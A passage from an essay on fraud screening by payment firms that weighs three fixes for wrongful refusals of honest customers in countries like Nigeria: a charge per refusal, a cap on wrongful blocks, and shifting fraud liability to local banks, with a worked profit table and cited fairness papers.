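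No company has published such figures for Nigeria. The defender is probably right about many refused purchases, since a shopper can often buy the same thing elsewhere. For freelancers whose clients will pay only through one company, the harm is probably much larger than the fee that company gives up, so the misspecification account seems more plausible.

### Three ways to repair the objective

If the harm matters, someone can put a price on it, limit the share of honest people a firm may refuse, or shift some of the fraud losses to another party. The table shows the effect of each repair on A and B after the imitation.

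| Repair | Normal-looking customers in A | Firm's profit from A and B | Fraud losses others cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refused | $8,000 | $0 |
| Charge of $1 for each honest person refused | Accepted | $980 | $0 |
| Limit of 5% on honest people refused in each country | Accepted | $1,470 | $0 |
| Another party covers half of each fraud loss | Accepted | $10,380 | $8,910 |

All three repairs get the 9,310 honest customers accepted and let in the same 160 extra frauds. They differ in who pays and in what a regulator would have to know.

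Setting a price requires an estimate of the harm, which can vary by group. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) assigns a cost to each combination of decision and true outcome, then averages the costs in each group. A firm can try to reduce either the difference between the groups or the loss of the worse-off group. With a harm of $5 per refusal, the average loss after the imitation is $4.90 per customer in A and nothing in B. If the firm also refused everyone in B, the difference would shrink to 9 cents, but nobody would be better off. Reducing the worse-off group's loss is therefore the safer aim.

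Charging the firm real money is harder than adding a price to its calculations. At $5 for each honest person refused, the firm would lose $980 on the two countries together, so it would have to raise its fees or close. If the charge covered only people who had applied, the firm might also stop taking applications from country A.

A limit on wrongful blocks avoids having to estimate harm, but it can be very expensive during an attack. If 1,000 fraudsters targeted the firm from A instead of 200, and 80% of them looked normal, accepting the normal-looking customers would cost the firm $69,890. If the firm instead faced a $1 charge per wrongful block, it could refuse everyone from A and pay $9,800. A limit therefore needs an exception for severe attacks, with an end date.

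Equal rates don't guarantee equal burdens either, as *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out. Suppose a firm at first refuses 10% of honest people in each country, then accepts them if they provide five units of proof. The average cost per honest customer is $5 in A and 50 cents in B. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) adds that any fixed cut-off treats some very similar people differently. With a cut-off of 1%, the firm accepts a customer with a risk of 0.99% and refuses one with a risk of 1.01%, even if it stays within each country's limit.

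The firm would voluntarily accept the normal-looking customers in A if another party covered at least $41 of the $99 it loses on each fraud. The customer's bank could cover this, but like any local partner, it may refuse the same people if it can't recognise fraudsters better than the firm can. A firm that bears less of the loss also has less reason to screen carefully.

Moving liability is therefore most promising where a local bank or wallet company knows its customers. Elsewhere, a regulator could start with a limit on wrongful blocks, since a release sample can show whether a firm is complying. The limit would also have to cover outright bans, or a firm could comply by closing its service to the whole country.
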